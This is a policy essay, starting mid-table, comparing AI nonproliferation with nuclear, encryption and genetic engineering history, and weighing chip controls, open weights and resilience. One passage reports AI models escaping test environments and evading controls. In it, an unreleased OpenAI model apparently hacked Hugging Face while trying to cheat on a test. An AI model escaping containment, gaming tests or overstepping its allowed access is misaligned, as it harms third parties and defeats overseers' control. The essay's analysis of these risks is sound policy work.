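| Detectability | Conspicuous plants and tests | Poor | Poor | Good for large data centres, poor for a downloaded model |
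| Main holders | States | State and university laboratories | Everyone | Companies |
| Speed of spread | Nine countries in eighty years | Several states over decades | Abroad soon after release | Open-weight models follow in months |

Chips are a weaker chokepoint than uranium. They give off no radiation, and many ordinary businesses have good reasons to buy them. Vermeer warns that control may become impossible if people can one day build dangerous models on general-purpose computers.

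Copying matters more in AI than it did with the bomb, because a thief who steals a model's weights has the finished product, not just a design. But a company that keeps its weights private can monitor how customers use the model, ban some of them, or withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic did in June 2026. No seller of encryption software had these powers. Publishing the weights gives them up for good, because users can strip out the safeguards and pass on copies. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and measures how quickly the loss of control becomes a problem.

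States built the first atomic bombs, but companies built the strongest AI models, and most of their customers use the models peacefully. A government that wants control over AI therefore has to get it from companies, through law or pressure.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In mid-2026 AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave them five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, ranging from tasks for a data analyst with little security knowledge to tasks for experts. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also tested the models on longer attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step break-in that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these attacks as a closed model from November 2025.

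AISI concluded that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on hacking, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the tests compare models with one another but don't show how they would do against a well-run company. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

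Other measurements give similar figures but no clear trend. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a running list kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the hacking gap at six to seven months. Epoch AI also found that the gap across many kinds of task averaged four months between January and May, up from about three the previous autumn.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview, the hacking model that Anthropic announced in April, would appear between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results can't predict this, since Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps it had measured.

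The price of a given ability falls as well. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released only five months later, cost 28 cents. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer lagged the best models by a year or less.

Attackers can do damage without the best model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Firefox's developers publish their fixes before the update goes out, which was much safer when only a skilled person could work out the flaw from the fix.

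### The strongest features for selected users

In 2026, American companies limited who could buy access to their AI models' most dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic still offers Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This is a two-tier regime run by a company, although officials increasingly influence who gets access.

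According to *Locked Down*, an essay by the AI policy writer Leicht, the US government stopped Anthropic from widening access and told OpenAI to hold back a series of models temporarily. An executive order has since assigned the NSA to define which models count as national security matters. It also set up a nominally voluntary process in which the government sees new models about four weeks before the public does. The White House's voluntary framework leaves out open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

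Chinese companies have also begun to limit what they share. In November Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker attacking abilities, and Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship private. A month earlier, China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reported that DeepSeek then said it might not publish the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous area unless its own analysis found a margin of safety. These promises are hard to check. An October analysis cited in the same report found that only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies had published safety test results.

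If Chinese companies keep withholding their strongest models, the gap between open and closed models may widen. But that gap would reflect only the models those companies publish, and they would have stronger ones that outsiders can't test.

Restricting access did not prevent the harm that models caused by acting on their own. In July an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Nobody had instructed it to, and it seems to have been trying to cheat on the test. Anthropic also reported that its models had evaded controls and attacked other organisations' websites. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later escaped from a testing environment at AISI, though it didn't try to break into other companies' sites.

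Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Leicht thinks these incidents came from the most safety-conscious companies only because nobody else yet had models strong enough to cause them. He is probably right, and he expects worse once careless developers catch up. But if a government reserves the strongest models for a few companies, those companies can still have accidents, much as the Soviet Union's control of its anthrax didn't protect the people of Sverdlovsk.

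### Chips as uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the most explicit case for nonproliferation in AI. They want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states, and they propose controls at three points:

- Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that records each chip, its buyer and any later transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, and satellites would look for undeclared ones. A chip could also work out roughly where it is by timing signals from known landmarks, and shut itself down in the wrong country.
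- Companies would protect their weights from hackers and disloyal staff. Governments would agree that nobody may publish the weights of a model with the skill of an expert virologist.
- Companies that sell access to models would train them to refuse dangerous requests and would check who their customers are.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that protecting model weights from a superpower would take years and would mean driving out the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. So they rely on mutual threats to restrain the superpowers. If one country tried to dominate through AI, its rivals could sabotage its data centres. The result would look much like the nuclear order, with a few powers, rather than one, deterring each other and agreeing to keep the technology from everyone else.

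The main evidence offered for controlling chips is a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But newer models are usually trained with both more computing power and better methods, so the correlation can't show how much computing power today's abilities will require in three years.

Toner expects the number of chips needed for a given AI ability to fall quickly. She separates *frontier targets*, such as knowing who is building the most advanced model, from *fixed-capability targets*, such as preventing a novice from getting help to make smallpox. Chip controls suit frontier targets because the most advanced models will always need the biggest data centres, but they work badly for fixed-capability targets. If a dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips when it first appears, and the number falls by a factor of ten every year,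 inspectors would have to track groups of 10,000 chips after one year and groups of 100 after three. These numbers are invented, but Toner thinks an ability often moves from a world-class data centre to a laptop with a good gaming chip in a couple of years.

She imagines a bomb that needs less uranium every year. At first inspectors would watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The rules would become more invasive and less effective.

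Toner proposes instead that governments strengthen defences during the *adaptation buffer*, her term for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. They could help power and water companies secure their systems, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Holding back open equivalents for a while lengthens the buffer, as does spotting a dangerous ability before anyone releases it. If testers see an ability coming three months before a company releases it, and an open-weight model matches it six months after the release, defenders get nine months. Delaying the open-weight model by a further year would give them 21 months.

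For the next year or two, Toner and Hendrycks and colleagues would take many of the same measures. Toner supports keeping the newest models private and thinks export controls may help limit how many actors can train frontier models. They disagree about whether anyone can keep a fixed capability away from terrorists indefinitely, and falling costs are strong evidence for Toner's view that nobody can. A ban on publishing virologist-level models might hold while only a handful of companies could train one, but more companies would have to obey it every year.

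The 2026 figures also count against her plan. She wrote of lags of months or years, and a gap of four to seven months leaves little time to replace old hospital equipment or build a vaccine factory. She accepts that very fast progress could defeat her strategy, and she doesn't offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape human control.

### What the encryption dispute proves

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that governments should prioritize *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from an attack. They cite the failed controls on encryption as a warning.

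Kapoor and Narayanan think AI controls can delay proliferation by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license new models, ban open-weight ones, and perhaps restrict where AI researchers can travel. They add that governments built the nuclear regime once but would have to extend an AI regime with every new digital technology that could do harm.

Narrower rules are another precedent. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

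The encryption dispute shows that governments struggle to contain software. But encryption mostly protects the people who use it, while a model that finds security flaws can help its user attack someone else. So we can infer little about how the spread of hacking models will turn out from the fact that the spread of encryption turned out well.

Their better precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers once took down some of the biggest websites. Applying this precedent to AI also requires assuming that defenders can install a repair before attackers exploit the flaw, and the Firefox results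 weaken that assumption.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because a software update can't protect people from a virus. Kapoor and Narayanan favor screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures are sensible, but they also control a chokepoint. The disagreement in biology is therefore mainly about whether to restrict AI models or materials, and restricting materials requires less power over everybody else.

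They acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. Washington is bad at this, while a president can restrict a few companies almost alone.

### Openness and the few companies at the front

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examined this trade two years before he published the vulnerable world hypothesis. It concluded that publishing AI research was mostly good in the short run, and that in the long run it would reduce the chance of a small group monopolizing the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk gave preventing such a monopoly as a reason for founding OpenAI, which now keeps its strongest models closed.

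Openness would also bring competitors closer together, which could mean that a developer loses its lead if it delays for safety work. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. With a lead of a year, it can take those six months and still be ahead. If its lead is only four months, its nearest rival will be two months ahead by the time the work is done.

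His most surprising point is that sharing the software may leave existing powers in charge. If everyone has the same methods, those with the most computing power will be ahead, and rich companies and governments can buy the most.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is more worried about who decides. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he objects that a few companies choose who may work on the most advanced models. His example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski argues that the company should never have assumed the decision was its own.

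He wants a large, publicly supported research centre with its own computing power, and cites the Internet, whose designers chose open standards that anyone could build on. The Internet is a weaker precedent for openness than it looks because, according to Vermeer, its early designers saw no serious danger to human safety or national security, so openness seemed to carry little risk. It does support the case for public funding, because the US government paid for much of the early network and then deliberately handed it over.

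Many people outside research also oppose tight restrictions on open-weight models. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that such restrictions currently threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security. In July Anthropic, whose leading models are closed, joined the chip maker Nvidia in opposing blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

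Leicht expects the government to take control of AI anyway, and thinks it could keep that control. Encryption escaped because it was too hard to contain, whereas AI companies depend on huge data centres, nervous investors and the goodwill of officials. A government with the best AI could also use it to watch for anyone trying to catch up. Leicht accepts that the security risks are real, so he focuses on how to divide control. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, Congress to pass a law soon, and independent evaluators to become better than the NSA at testing models.

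The falling costs Toner describes and the lasting control Leicht describes can both occur. Officials could hold a permanent lead in the newest AI and still fail to keep last year's hacking tools from criminals. The result would be both concentrated power and proliferation.

### Research on the analogies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into four subjects: the early atomic years, strategy between rivals, international bodies, and domestic safety rules. Many of the works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of those also stress its limits. Software is harder to inspect than plutonium, companies do most AI development, and no event has united governments as Hiroshima did.

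Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful even where the technologies differ. She says the comparison gives writers a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, shows which policies would fail, and makes bold ideas respectable, since American officials once seriously proposed giving up the bomb. Her point is fair, but her method favours it. She included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so writers who think the comparison is useless were unlikely to appear.

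Vermeer's RAND study compares AI with four technologies: nuclear energy, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He suggests borrowing from nuclear rules if AI proves dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track, and from the Internet if it proves mostly harmless. If AI proves cheap and dangerous, he prefers the example of genetic engineering and warns against relying on controlling software or weights. By late 2026, the strongest closed models fit his dangerous and expensive category, and open-weight hacking models fit the dangerous and cheap one.

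Genetic engineering is only a partly encouraging precedent. In the 1970s scientists around the world voluntarily halted certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for restarting them. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, despite public warnings and his country's regulations. Vermeer credits the earlier success to a small group of researchers who agreed about the danger. AI researchers don't agree about the danger of AI, and when some of them called for a pause in 2023, companies ignored it.

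### The lessons in turn

Secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb by a few years at most, and it would probably delay rivals in AI by less. Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, expects that even with security like that at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Secrecy also made American officials overconfident about their lead, and that lesson also applies to AI. According to Leicht, the government plans to classify its decisions about which models are dangerous, so few outsiders will be able to point out mistakes.

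Controlling materials worked much better than controlling knowledge. This lesson carries over to AI only while a leading model needs more chips than anyone can buy unnoticed and few companies can make those chips. Even then, chip controls can limit the next model but not abilities that have already spread. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export rules can still help only at the right chokepoints.

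The nuclear order also needed the United States and the Soviet Union to work together. According to one study that Hatz describes, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to stop newcomers. An AI treaty would need the same from Washington and Beijing. China's proposed export ban might be a start, but Charles Li, an analyst whom Ding and Anderson quote, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets, so the ban doesn't necessarily mean that China is willing to limit them.

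The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that rivals will reject terms that preserve one country's lead. This lesson applies equally to AI, because Chinese officials would see a treaty that froze development while American companies were ahead much as Soviet officials saw Baruch's terms.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale. A ban on certain kinds of AI would probably fail the same way if inspectors had only software to examine. Several of the works Hatz reviews propose counting chips in data centres instead, which could make cheating much harder as long as dangerous training still needs large data centres.

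States have been more dangerous than private groups with biological weapons because they had more skill, but AI could change that. Toner reports that OpenAI described one of its models as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. That judgement came from tests of the model, not from watching novices succeed in a laboratory. Practical laboratory skill is still hard to get, and the old pattern will last only while that remains true. The pattern is already weaker in hacking, since the security firm CrowdStrike found in October that attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

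The American government could stop risky virus experiments by refusing to fund them. That doesn't work with AI, because companies raise their own money. The history of laboratory accidents carries over much better, since AI companies' own tests have already caused harm. After the Hugging Face attack, the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Leicht wants something like the US agency that investigates air crashes, which can demand evidence but doesn't regulate airlines.

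Surveillance agencies claimed to have disrupted 54 plots, but the number fell sharply once independent reviewers read the files. The same need for independent review applies to anyone who asks the public to trust secret evidence, including AI companies that describe the dangers of their own products and officials who cite those dangers to restrict a competitor.

The encryption dispute showed that nobody can recall software once it is published. This is also true of open-weight models, but not of closed ones. American courts gave some support to the argument that computer code is speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech too. He thinks any licensing system should include free speech protections either way.

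Private guns did little to restrain governments, and open-weight models would probably do little too. Someone with a model on one computer would face a government that can run thousands of copies of a better one. Open-weight models do give people some independence, though. Foreigners who lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June could have kept using an open-weight model, since no company or government could withdraw it.

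Governments gave up power most completely when they had little use for it. This lesson is discouraging for AI, because a government that controls the strongest AI would find more uses for it every year. Falling costs will break a monopoly on any one ability without anyone's consent, but they won't end the licences, inspections and lists of approved users that officials set up to protect that monopoly. An end date would therefore matter more for those legal powers than for a restriction on any single model, because the next open-weight release could make such a restriction pointless within months.
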